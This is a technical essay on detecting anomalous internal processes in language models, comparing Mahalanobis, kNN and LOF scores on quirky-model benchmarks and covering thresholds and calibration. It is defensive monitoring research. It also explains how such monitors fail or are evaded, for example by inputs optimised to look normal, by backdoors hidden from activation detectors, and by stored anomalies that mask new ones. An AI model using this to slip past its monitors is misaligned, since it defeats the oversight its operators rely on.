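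The paper's appendix shows that its LOF figure for Mistral comes from scores combined across layers. LOF's combined results on nine tasks average 0.846, while its layer averages come to 0.749. The appendix has no combined results for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. That method's layer averages come to 0.757 and its results at layer 25 to 0.836, neither of which matches the published 0.816. The first update does list combined results, which average 0.871. The Mahalanobis distance therefore leads by 2.5 points on Mistral when both scores combine layers, and the paper probably shows LOF ahead because it summarizes the two methods' results differently.

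Both published figures for Llama are averages of combined results, and LOF's two-point lead comes entirely from the SciQ task. Llama never learned to behave differently under the two kinds of name on that task, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the published averages match the appendix only if SciQ and hemisphere, another task Llama failed to learn, are included. Without SciQ, both methods average 0.783. Llama also failed to separate the names on the hard NLI questions. Without all three tasks, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and LOF averages 0.843.

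Even in this comparison, LOF may have used only one layer, while the Mahalanobis distance used several. On all ten tasks with Llama, LOF's combined AUROC is identical to its layer average, as expected if it used a single layer. The two figures differ for the Mahalanobis distance. Each task also had only one finetuned copy of each model, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

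Neither report includes a test of the plain kNN distance, although it did much better than LOF in the one image test that included both. The quirky-model results for LOF therefore don't show how well local scores work in general.

### Results by task

The combined results for each task vary much more than the averages do:

| Task | Mistral, LOF | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, LOF | Llama, Mahalanobis |
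|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Squaring | – | – | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.491 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.988 | 0.583 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.488 | 0.541 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.558 | 0.532 |
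| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.365 |

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance outperforms LOF on eight of nine tasks, but the gap is large only on hemisphere. On Llama, it does better on multiplication, squaring and sentiment, and LOF does better on the other five tasks where their scores differ. On four of those five, both methods score close to chance or worse, so LOF's lead has much practical meaning only on modular addition.

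Both scores work very well on arithmetic with either model. On population, the Mahalanobis distance is perfect on Mistral but no better than chance on Llama, so testing the detector only on Mistral would have badly misled an operator about how well it works on Llama.

SciQ is a special case because the proposed answer is correct for over 99% of the easy questions and wrong for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice therefore nearly always says "true" in the reference set and "false" in the test set. When Bob disagrees with her on a hard question, he says "true", which makes his activations more like those in the reference set than hers are. A detector that merely recognised the answer would wrongly rank Alice's inputs as more anomalous than Bob's, which would explain why LOF's AUROC on Mistral falls to 0.296 on the questions where they disagree.

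The imbalance does not always prevent detection. In the population task, Alice's answers change just as completely, from all "true" to all "false", yet both scores detect Bob almost perfectly on Mistral. In that case, the activations must distinguish Alice from Bob clearly enough to outweigh the change in her answers.

### What the correlation of 0.97 means

Johnston and colleagues plotted the AUROC of LOF against that of the Mahalanobis distance, with one point for each task and layer, and found a correlation of 0.97. They infer that activation-based detectors mostly draw the same distinctions. The correlation shows that both methods perform well on the same tasks and layers, but not that they flag the same inputs.

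The AUROCs of LOF and the Mahalanobis distance can be perfectly correlated across tasks even if the two scores clearly detect different anomalies on one of them. Suppose a task has 100 anomalies. LOF ranks the first 50 above every normal input and scatters the other 50 at random among the normal inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the Mahalanobis distance ranks the other 50 at the top and scatters the first 50, its AUROC is also 0.75. If both scores are at chance on a second task and perfect on a third, the correlation between their AUROCs across the three tasks is 1.

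The tasks in the experiment differ greatly in difficulty, which by itself produces a high correlation. Where both scores have an AUROC near 1, both rank nearly all the anomalies above the normal inputs, so they agree. On sentiment or NLI they might make quite different mistakes. To find out, a researcher would have to correlate the scores of individual inputs within a task, or check whether flagging an input when either score is high catches more anomalies at the same rate of false alarms.

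A correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap. If LOF's AUROC were five points lower than the other score's everywhere, the correlation would still be perfect, so the 0.97 correlation can't be used to tell which score is better.

### Attribution features favour LOF

LOF has a clearer advantage when the detector uses attribution features in place of activations. These features estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. If a is the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) and ā is that head's mean output, the estimated effect of replacing a with ā is

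effect ≈ (ā − a)ᵀ g.

Here g is the gradient with respect to a of the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". If a = (2, 1), ā = (1, 1) and g = (0.5, −3), the effect is −0.5. The second entry of a contributes nothing, despite its large gradient, because it already equals its mean. Computing the effect for every head in a layer gives one vector per input, which the detector scores as it would an activation. The hope is that Bob's answers depend on different heads than Alice's do.

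On Llama, LOF averaged an AUROC of 0.730 on these features and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.639, both using combined scores. Without SciQ, hemisphere and NLI, which Llama failed to learn, LOF still averaged more, at 0.829 against 0.703. LOF's lead was largest on sentiment (0.659 against 0.322) and multiplication (0.896 against 0.663). On Mistral, the average lead was smaller, at 0.850 against 0.827.

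The number of dimensions may be part of the reason. An attribution vector has one entry per attention head, so it has a few dozen entries, while an activation has thousands. With fewer dimensions, near and far neighbours should be easier to tell apart. The reports do not test this explanation. In EleutherAI's plots for the first layer on the population task, Bob's attribution vectors varied much more than Alice's along the main direction but did not form a separate group. EleutherAI was surprised that LOF did not do better there, since another method based on neighbours had clearly separated the two.

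Attribution features did worse than activations on average, but they detected some anomalies that activations missed. In the first update, LOF's combined AUROC for NLI on Mistral was 0.925 on attribution features and 0.513 on activations. The correlation between LOF on attribution features and the Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues also found some tasks and layers where activations did no better than chance and attribution features did modestly better, while the opposite was much rarer.

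Simple combinations of the two kinds of detector didn't help, although detectors that work differently should be useful together. Joining the two feature vectors before computing the Mahalanobis distance gave 0.850 on Mistral, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone.

Using only features from attention heads may also miss the relevant part of the network. When EleutherAI swapped internal values between matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between two of the last feed-forward blocks (the other main component of each layer) appeared to play a large role in switching behaviour on several tasks. An operator could not use this swapping method for detection, because it needs known examples of Bob.

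### PCA, autoencoders and flows

Computing the Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components lowered its average score on Mistral from 0.871 to a reported 0.796. The task results in the same update average 0.828, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Hemisphere fell from 0.988 to 0.754, which suggests that Alice and Bob differed there in directions that PCA had dropped. But NLI rose from 0.568 to 0.673 and sentiment from 0.687 to 0.760, so the dropped directions probably contributed mostly noise on those tasks.

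More elaborate features made little difference on Llama. In its second update, EleutherAI used a sparse autoencoder and a normalising flow that had both been trained on Llama before the quirky finetuning. The published averages are close to the 0.741 of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations:

| Features | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of active features never active in the reference set | 0.737 |
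| Sparse autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance without correlations | 0.729 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | The flow's own density | 0.581 |

The flow's own density did badly, probably because finetuning or the unusual prompts had moved even normal activations away from the distribution the flow was trained on. Computing a new mean and covariance from the reference set corrected for this. The resulting scores were so close to those on raw activations for each task that the flow seems to have added nothing.

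Two methods that don't measure distance from a reference set did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements had an average AUROC of 0.642. The other method, which measured how much the model's answer changed when the prompt suggested "no" and repeated the question, scored 0.506, close to chance.

### Quantum entropy, an offline score

The best results came from an offline score called quantum entropy, which uses the whole batch of test inputs. It first whitens the test activations with the covariance of the reference set. A batch of only normal inputs like those in the reference set would then have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a much larger variance in one direction suggests a group of anomalies. The score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction of largest variance.

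In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, an anomaly displaced by six standard deviations in one direction raised the Mahalanobis score by only 0.4 standard deviations. If half of a batch has that displacement, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 10. With enough test inputs, the detector can find this direction and identify the anomalies by their displacement along it.

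On Mistral, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.871 for the best online score. It improved most on the tasks where the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly, reaching 0.975 on sentiment and 0.814 on NLI. On Llama, its average was 0.791, but its scores on most non-arithmetic tasks remained close to chance. Other offline scores did less well on Mistral. Comparing the fit of a Gaussian for the reference set with the fit of another for the test batch gave 0.828, and fitting a mixture of two Gaussians gave 0.778.

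The gain will probably be smaller when anomalies are rare. If 1% of the batch has the six-standard-deviation displacement, the variance in that direction rises only to about 1.36. Even with ten test inputs for every dimension, chance would produce apparent variances of up to about 1.7, so the batch would give the detector little help in finding the right direction.

### Why detection failed on Llama

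EleutherAI found that one number explained the Mahalanobis distance's success quite well. This number compares the distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation with the overall spread of the test activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance).

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well where S was below 0.01, and that few did badly where it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception.

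These values fit the earlier Gaussian example. With 4,096 independent entries of variance 1, the total variance is 4,096. If S = 0.01, the squared displacement is about 41, which raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by less than half a standard deviation and gives an AUROC of about 0.62. If S = 0.1, the squared displacement is about 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. The match is only approximate because real activations don't vary equally in every direction, but the example shows how a tenfold increase in S can take a detector from little better than chance to nearly perfect.

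Llama's activations separated Alice from Bob less than Mistral's did. Its behaviour also differed less between the two on the non-arithmetic tasks, mostly because its answers were less confident. This smaller difference in behaviour explains only some of the detection failures. Llama did learn Bob's shortcut for sentiment, yet neither score could detect it from activations. Conversely, detectors did well on Mistral's modular addition, although its behaviour barely changed with the name. EleutherAI concluded that these methods can miss anomalous behaviour of practical importance, and stopped prioritising the work.

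Calculating S requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs only the model's outputs, but the best candidate, how much the output scores vary, explained only about a fifth of the variation in S. An operator therefore has no reliable way to tell from normal data alone whether a detector will work on a given model.

Johnston and colleagues raise the possibility that anomalies are harder to detect in models trained on more text, since Llama is the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Mallen and colleagues had found no significant variation among their eight models, although they used the easier version of the test.

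### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and backdoors

Researchers used outlier scores on language models before the quirky-model tests. According to Johnston and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) used a modified Mahalanobis distance to reject harmful or unusual requests, and reported that detection was easier in larger models. When Mallen and colleagues tried this score on the quirky models, where the aim was to detect an unusual internal process rather than an unfamiliar request, it lowered the average AUROC by two to six points, depending on the probe. Johnston and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that it did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

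An outlier score can also supplement a detector trained on examples of harm. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined guard models, which are trained to judge whether a response is safe, with the Mahalanobis distance, perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model), or both. The combinations consistently caught more misaligned responses than guard models alone. The Mahalanobis distance helped most on the datasets whose activations lay furthest from the axis between safe and unsafe examples, where one would expect a guard model's training to be least useful.

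Some positive results come from very easy tests. In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) trained a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples, on activations from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The normal prompts were about machine learning or AI safety, and one of the anomalies asked for a margarita recipe. The method gave very good results at several layers, but the reference set had only 20 prompts. The test set had 10 normal prompts and 10 anomalies, so each missed anomaly lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points. Pan also used labelled anomalies to set the threshold and did not compare the method with kNN, LOF or the Mahalanobis distance.

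*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) comes closest to directly testing kNN against the Mahalanobis distance. It studies how to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, in models that take both images and text. On one such model, LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version had the best AUROC, 0.986, while the nearest-neighbour version had significantly fewer false positives and a better balance between false positives and missed jailbreaks. Which version is preferable depends on the threshold an operator needs.

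Both versions use malicious examples as well as normal ones, and this probably matters more than which version is used. Giving malicious examples to an earlier detector that had only modelled normal inputs raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. An operator who can collect examples of the attacks in question should use them. The online detectors in the quirky-model tests had no such examples. Detecting anomalies without them is harder, and is the problem mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to solve.

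Other detectors measure how activations change from layer to layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among normal prompts and tracks how their ranks change across layers, so the method can flag a prompt that has close neighbours at every layer. Both local and global scores can miss inputs optimised to look normal.

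To detect backdoors, where a hidden trigger changes a model's behaviour, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a global score. It takes the change in the last token's activation from one layer to the next, and divides each entry's deviation from the reference mean by that entry's standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score. The clearest anomalies appeared in entries that hardly vary on normal inputs, unlike the difference between Alice and Bob in EleutherAI's population plots. The best layers varied between models (middle layers in Llama 3 and late ones in Gemma 2, for example), so the method monitors all layers and combines their scores.

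*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still uses a reference set but does not measure distances between activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how each change affects the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the new input and on the reference inputs. If the model uses the same internal process for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags an input if its loss does not rise and fall with the loss on any reference input.

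*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor in language models, including models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations. On image classifiers, its method averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of defence quality, against 0.83 for the next best method. The method comes closer to testing whether two inputs share a mechanism than an activation distance does, but it evaluates each input under many altered versions of the model, which is likely to take far more computation than a single Mahalanobis distance or neighbour search.

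## Choosing the layer, reference set, neighbours and threshold

In the quirky-model tests, the choice of scoring method mattered less than the model, the task and how the detector combined layers. A builder can rarely change the model or the task, but several other decisions can make a good scoring method perform badly. They are easiest to make in this order: the layer and token, the reference set, the number of neighbours, the threshold, and the way to combine layers. The builder can check most of them using only normal inputs.

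### Layer and token position

A detector that does badly at most layers can still do well when its scores are combined across layers. On the population task with Mistral, EleutherAI found that the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.635 using one layer at a time, but 1.000 using the combined scores from all layers. The useful layers also vary by task. On the sentiment task, activations at layer 16 differed between "true" and "false" answers but not between Alice and Bob, and even at layer 28 the activations for Alice and Bob differed only slightly.

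The best layer also varies by model. Johnston and colleagues list layer 25 as the best single layer for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral and layer 10 on Llama, although both models have 32 layers. Finding those layers required labelled anomalies, which an operator doesn't have. It is safer to monitor several layers spread through the network, such as every fourth one. Adjacent layers add little information because each layer only adds to the same residual stream.

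In models like these, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. This makes the last token a sensible default. Averaging over all tokens dilutes an anomaly that affects only a few. If 5 tokens out of 200 move by some distance, the average moves by a fortieth of that distance. Averaging also reduces random variation, but by a factor of 14 at most, so the anomaly stands out at most about a third as much as it would in a single affected token.

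Scoring every token avoids the dilution but produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and 200 independent tokens, about 18% of normal prompts would contain at least one token over the threshold. The builder should score each prompt by its highest token score and set the threshold on those prompt scores. Longer prompts have more chances of a high score, so it is worth checking the false-alarm rate by prompt length.

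To check the layer and position, the builder can read the reference prompts nearest to each of twenty held-out prompts. If the neighbours share a final word or a template but contain unrelated requests, the distances mostly reflect surface features. It may help to use a later layer, or to take activations at a fixed token at the end of every prompt.

### The reference set

The reference set has to cover everything the operator wants the detector to accept. The quirky-model reference sets deliberately did not, since they contained only easy questions. A held-out sample collected in the same way, such as the second group of easy questions that EleutherAI set aside, cannot reveal such a gap. The builder should therefore set the threshold using inputs from real use, or inputs as close to it as possible.

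Held-out prompts make gaps in the reference set's coverage easy to find. The builder sorts them by language, task, length and difficulty, and counts the false alarms in each group. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate should flag about 5 out of 100 prompts of one kind, give or take 2. If it flags 12, the reference set probably contains too few prompts of that kind.

Duplicates make kNN distances too small. If the reference set contains every activation ten times, a search with k = 10 finds ten copies of the nearest activation and gives the same distance as k = 1 would without the duplicates. Near-duplicates, such as activations from prompts that fill different names into one template, have almost the same effect.

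Duplicates can also lower the threshold. Suppose 80% of the collected prompts are near-copies from an automated test script, and the builder splits all the prompts randomly between the reference set and the held-out set. The held-out copies have kNN distances close to zero, so the 5% of held-out prompts above the threshold all come from the other 20%, and make up a quarter of that group. The detector then flags a quarter of normal prompts from real users. A spike of held-out scores near zero is a sign of this problem.

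If the copies come from a script whose prompts users will never send, the builder should delete them. If users do repeat a prompt, the reference set needs only one copy, but the held-out set should keep the repeats because the threshold has to match real traffic. Turns from one conversation also resemble one another, so a held-out turn may have close neighbours from its own conversation, which a turn from a new conversation would not have. Taking one turn per conversation is therefore safer. Clusters of stored anomalies can also hide new anomalies by giving them close neighbours, and comparing kNN distances at a small and a large k helps to find these clusters.

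The builder then splits the normal inputs into the reference set and a calibration set, which is used only to set the threshold. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used 45,000 images to estimate means and covariances and another 5,000 for calibration. *ConfHit* (2026) states that this kind of calibration requires data that were not used to fit the score. The builder therefore can't use the calibration set to choose k, the layers or the number of PCA dimensions either.

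Magesh and colleagues took their calibration images from the classifier's training set. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, point out that the network's weights depend on its training images, so the scores of those images may differ systematically from the scores of new ones. In their tests, calibrating on images the network had never seen made no meaningful difference. A language model finetuned for many passes over a small dataset might behave differently, so its calibration prompts should not come from the finetuning data.

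### The number of neighbours

A small k makes the score noisy, because the number of reference points in a region varies by chance. It varies by about a third in a region expected to contain 10 points, and by about a tenth in one expected to contain 100. With a large k, the neighbourhood may extend beyond the group of inputs to which the new activation belongs.

A group of similar prompts needs more than k members in the reference set for the detector to treat it as normal. In a reference set of n prompts, k/n is therefore roughly the smallest share that a legitimate group can have. For example, a reference set of 20,000 prompts might include 40 in Welsh, whose activations lie apart from the rest. With k = 20, a new Welsh prompt has a normal kNN distance. With k = 50, its 50th neighbour has to be a prompt in another language, so the distance jumps and the detector may flag every Welsh prompt.

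This is a practical reason to scale k with the size of the reference set. If the builder collects 40,000 prompts, about 80 will be in Welsh. Doubling k to 40 then keeps the smallest acceptable share at 0.1%. Leaving k at 20 would lower it to 0.05%, which would also make it easier for a small group of stored anomalies to pass as normal.

Sun and colleagues chose values of k equal to 0.1% of the reference set on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and about 0.08% on ImageNet. A reasonable starting point is therefore 0.1%, with a minimum k of 10. The builder can then halve and double k and compare how the detector ranks held-out normal prompts. If the ranking changes a lot, the builder can inspect the prompts that moved most to find out why. They may belong to a rare group that has fewer than k examples in the reference set once k is doubled, or they may have moved at random because k is too small.

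### Conformal p-values

A threshold can come directly from the calibration scores, with no assumption about the shape of the activations. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this method for outlier detection. The conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1),

where n is now the number of calibration inputs. The detector flags the input if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept.

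With 999 calibration inputs, a new input that scores higher than all of them has p = 1/1,000 = 0.001, the smallest possible value. If 19 calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's score, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. At α = 0.05, the detector flags an input if no more than 49 calibration scores are at least as large as its own.

If the calibration inputs and a new normal input are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order, the new input has a probability of at most α of getting a p-value of α or less. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In the example, a new normal input is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This guarantee holds for kNN distance, LOF or any other score, even one that can't detect anomalies, because it only limits false alarms.

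Exchangeability fails if the calibration questions are easier than the questions in use, or if normal activations change over time. The operator can detect this by labelling a sample of recent inputs and checking the p-values of the normal ones. About 10% should be below 0.1, about 20% below 0.2, and so on. If too many are small, the detector raises more false alarms than α allows.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has one calibration set, which may contain too few high scores. Bates and colleagues show that, for continuous scores, the real false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The table gives the standard deviation of this rate in percentage points.

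| Intended false-alarm rate | 999 calibration inputs | 9,999 calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A thousand calibration inputs are plenty to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate but too few for a 0.1% rate, where the typical error is as large as the rate itself. With a 0.1% target, there is a 13.5% chance that the real false-positive rate is more than double the intended one.

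Bates and colleagues also provide a correction for operators who need more than an average guarantee. It raises the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid for the operator's own calibration set at every threshold simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. These higher p-values cause the detector to miss more anomalies.

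### The chi-squared threshold

The Mahalanobis distance has an older threshold that needs no calibration set. If the activations of normal inputs are Gaussian, with a mean and covariance that are known exactly, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. A threshold at the 95th percentile is 18.3 for 10 dimensions and about 4,246 for 4,096.

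In high dimension, this threshold is very sensitive to errors in the estimated variance. The squared distance averages 4,096, and the threshold is less than 4% higher. If the true variance in every direction were 4% larger than the estimate, the average would rise to about 4,260, above the threshold, and the detector would flag more than half of all normal inputs.

Errors of this size are unavoidable when the builder has to estimate the covariance. With ten reference activations per dimension, new normal activations have an average squared distance of about 4,550, so the chi-squared threshold would flag nearly all of them even if the data were exactly Gaussian. Real activations also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the smallest distance over several classes doesn't follow a chi-squared distribution. A conformal threshold on the same Mahalanobis distance avoids these problems because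 the calibration scores contain the same errors as the new scores.

A chi-squared threshold is still useful as a diagnostic. If it flags far more than 5% of the calibration inputs, the covariance estimate is poor, the activations are not Gaussian, or the calibration inputs differ from the reference set.

### Combining layers

Scores from different layers have different scales, so one layer can dominate the sum when they are added. In one of EleutherAI's tests, which used attribution features for multiplication, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.745 over single layers but 0.502 when the layers' scores were combined. A few layers with very large scores could have caused this drop, though EleutherAI did not investigate it.

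A sum of scores can miss anomalies even when the scores are on the same scale. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two standardised scores, where an anomaly raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The sum then has the same distribution as for normal inputs, so a detector based on it cannot catch the anomaly. If the anomaly raises both scores, the sum works better than looking at each separately.

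Converting each layer's score to a p-value puts all layers on a common scale. Haroush and colleagues use two standard ways to combine K p-values. Fisher's method sums −2 log p over all of them. Simes' method sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by K/i and takes the minimum. The table shows p-values from four layers for two inputs.

| Input | p-values | Fisher (higher is more anomalous) | Simes (lower is more anomalous) |
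|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 13.5 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.08, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 18.9 | 0.12 |

Fisher's method ranks B as more anomalous because all four of its layers are slightly unusual, while Simes' method ranks A higher because one of its layers is very unusual. Simes' method therefore suits anomalies that appear at only a few layers, as on the population task.

*CODiT* (2022) uses Fisher's method to combine the p-values from several tests of one input. The method's formula for the combined p-value requires independent p-values, but those from different layers processing the same input are far from independent. In the extreme case where four layers always give identical p-values, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 14%.

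Haroush and colleagues solve this by treating the combined value as a new score. They also compute this score for held-out normal inputs, and compare the new input's score with those to get its conformal p-value. This step corrects for dependence between layers, so the earlier p-values can be rough. They report that using many layers improved accuracy by 50% on average over single-layer versions of their detector. They also warn that layers with no information about the anomaly weaken either method, which is a reason to monitor eight layers instead of all 32.

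Magesh and colleagues correct for dependence with a stricter threshold. They flag an input if, for some i, its i-th smallest p-value is at most

αi / (K · C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

The sum in C allows for any dependence, and the margin ε makes the guarantee hold with high probability for the operator's own calibration set. Together they make it harder to detect an input that is unusual at only one layer. With 11 scores, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.00075 to raise an alarm by itself, which requires more than 1,300 calibration inputs.

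In their experiments with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination made detection more even across types of anomaly. They tested four collections of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer detected 82.8% to 91.0% of anomalies, depending on the collection. Combining this distance over five layers gave 87.9% to 98.1%. Adding five scores based on correlations within each layer, plus the energy score, gave 97.0% to 98.0%. Layer 4 was the most useful for house numbers, and layers 2, 3 and 5 for the other three collections.

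### How many alarms are real

Even a valid threshold can produce mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal inputs and 65% of anomalies, and one input in 1,000 is an anomaly. The two flagging rates are close to those Liang and colleagues measured for the output-probability method, which had an AUROC of 95.3%. An operator with 10,000 inputs a day would have to review about 500 false alarms to find six or seven of the ten anomalies, so only about 1.3% of the alarms would be real.

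For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.065%. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be that small. A stricter threshold also catches fewer anomalies, so AUROC is a poor guide here. The builder should measure the detection rate at the false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle.

A second, slower check on flagged inputs can help more than a stricter threshold. If it keeps 2% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, about one false alarm and 0.59 anomalies remain per 1,000 inputs, so 37% of the remaining alarms are real. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Running LOF after kNN on the same activations would probably not meet this assumption.

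An operator who reviews inputs in batches can also control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is at most α, again on average over calibration sets. In a batch of 1,000 with a single anomaly and α = 0.1, the anomaly needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 to be flagged alone, which is possible only with at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

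Pooling a batch's p-values to test whether it contains any anomaly is riskier, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time when samples are large and there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs.

### A test plan

Published comparisons often differ in preprocessing as well as in score, so a builder should compare scores on identical activations. This means using the same layers, tokens, reference set and calibration set throughout, and running Mahalanobis distance, kNN distance and LOF each on the raw, length-normalised and whitened activations. Conformal p-values then allow the scores to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

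The planted anomalies should differ in kind, because a score that does well on one may miss another. A useful collection would include:

- unfamiliar but harmless prompts, such as a new language or subject
- prompts that trigger a second way of answering, which the builder has trained into a copy of the model under many different names
- prompts where that second way gives the right answer, so that the detector cannot succeed by recognising errors
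- displacements of known size added to normal activations, along directions of both high and low variance
- a few dozen anomalies of one kind hidden in the reference set, to see which scores still catch new ones

Finetuning a copy of the model changes its normal activations, so the copy needs its own reference and calibration sets. The test set should include hard or rare normal prompts, because a detector that flags them has only learned to recognise unfamiliar prompts. The builder should also keep one kind of anomaly out of all tuning and test on it once, at the end.

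The two scores should then be compared input by input. Suppose there are 200 anomalies of one kind. The Mahalanobis distance catches 120 and kNN catches 110, with 90 caught by both. The scores therefore disagree on 50 anomalies, of which the Mahalanobis distance catches 30 and kNN catches 20. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so this result does not establish which score is better.

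The overlap is more informative. Together, the scores catch 140 of the 200 anomalies, or 70%, compared with 60% for the Mahalanobis distance alone. However, flagging an input when either score is high also combines their false alarms. For a fair comparison, the builder gives each score a 2.5% threshold, so that the pair flags at most 5% of normal inputs, and recounts the anomalies caught. If the pair still catches clearly more than the better score does alone at 5%, running both is worth the extra computation. The builder can use the anomalies that both scores miss to find where the detector needs different layers or features.

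Results should be kept separate for each kind of anomaly, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Repeating the test on two or three finetuned copies of the model shows how much of any difference comes from the training run. Mistral and Llama gave very different results on the same tasks, so the test should use the model the detector will monitor.

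## When normal activations shift

A threshold limits false alarms only while new normal inputs resemble the calibration inputs. A reference shift is a change in the distribution of normal activations after the builder collects the reference set. It can cause false alarms or hide anomalies, and the right remedy depends on its cause.

### Four causes of shift

Take a reference set of 1,000 activations with two entries, drawn from a Gaussian centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. With k = 10, the thresholds that accept 95% of normal inputs are about 2.4 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.6 for the kNN distance. The table shows what happens when the normal activations move. (The new topic has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other groups have 1.)

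| Cause | New centre | Mahalanobis distance at the centre | kNN distance at the centre | Normal inputs each score flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.14 | 5% |
| Harder inputs of the same kind | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.25 | about 25% |
| A fine-tuned model | (4, 0) | 4 | 1.8 | about 95% |
| A new topic | (6, 0) | 6 | 3.8 | all |

Harder inputs still overlap with the reference set, so the detector flags only some of them. The same would happen with hard Alice questions and a reference set of easy ones. Using a middle layer may reduce this shift, because the changes that Jin and colleagues linked to difficulty were weaker there than in the final layer.

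A change in the mix of inputs can raise the false-alarm rate even though each input's score stays the same. Suppose 900 reference activations are centred on the origin and 100, from a rarer kind of prompt, are centred on (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A single-mean Mahalanobis threshold set for 5% false alarms overall flags about 45% of the rarer prompts and under 1% of the others. For kNN, the rates are about 30% and 2%. If the rarer prompts grow to half of all traffic, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 23% for the Mahalanobis distance and 16% for kNN.

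Changing the model can move every activation even if the inputs stay the same, and this can also lower the scores. If an update halved all activations, false alarms would almost disappear, but an anomaly would move from (4, 0) to (2, 0), where both scores would be too low to flag it.

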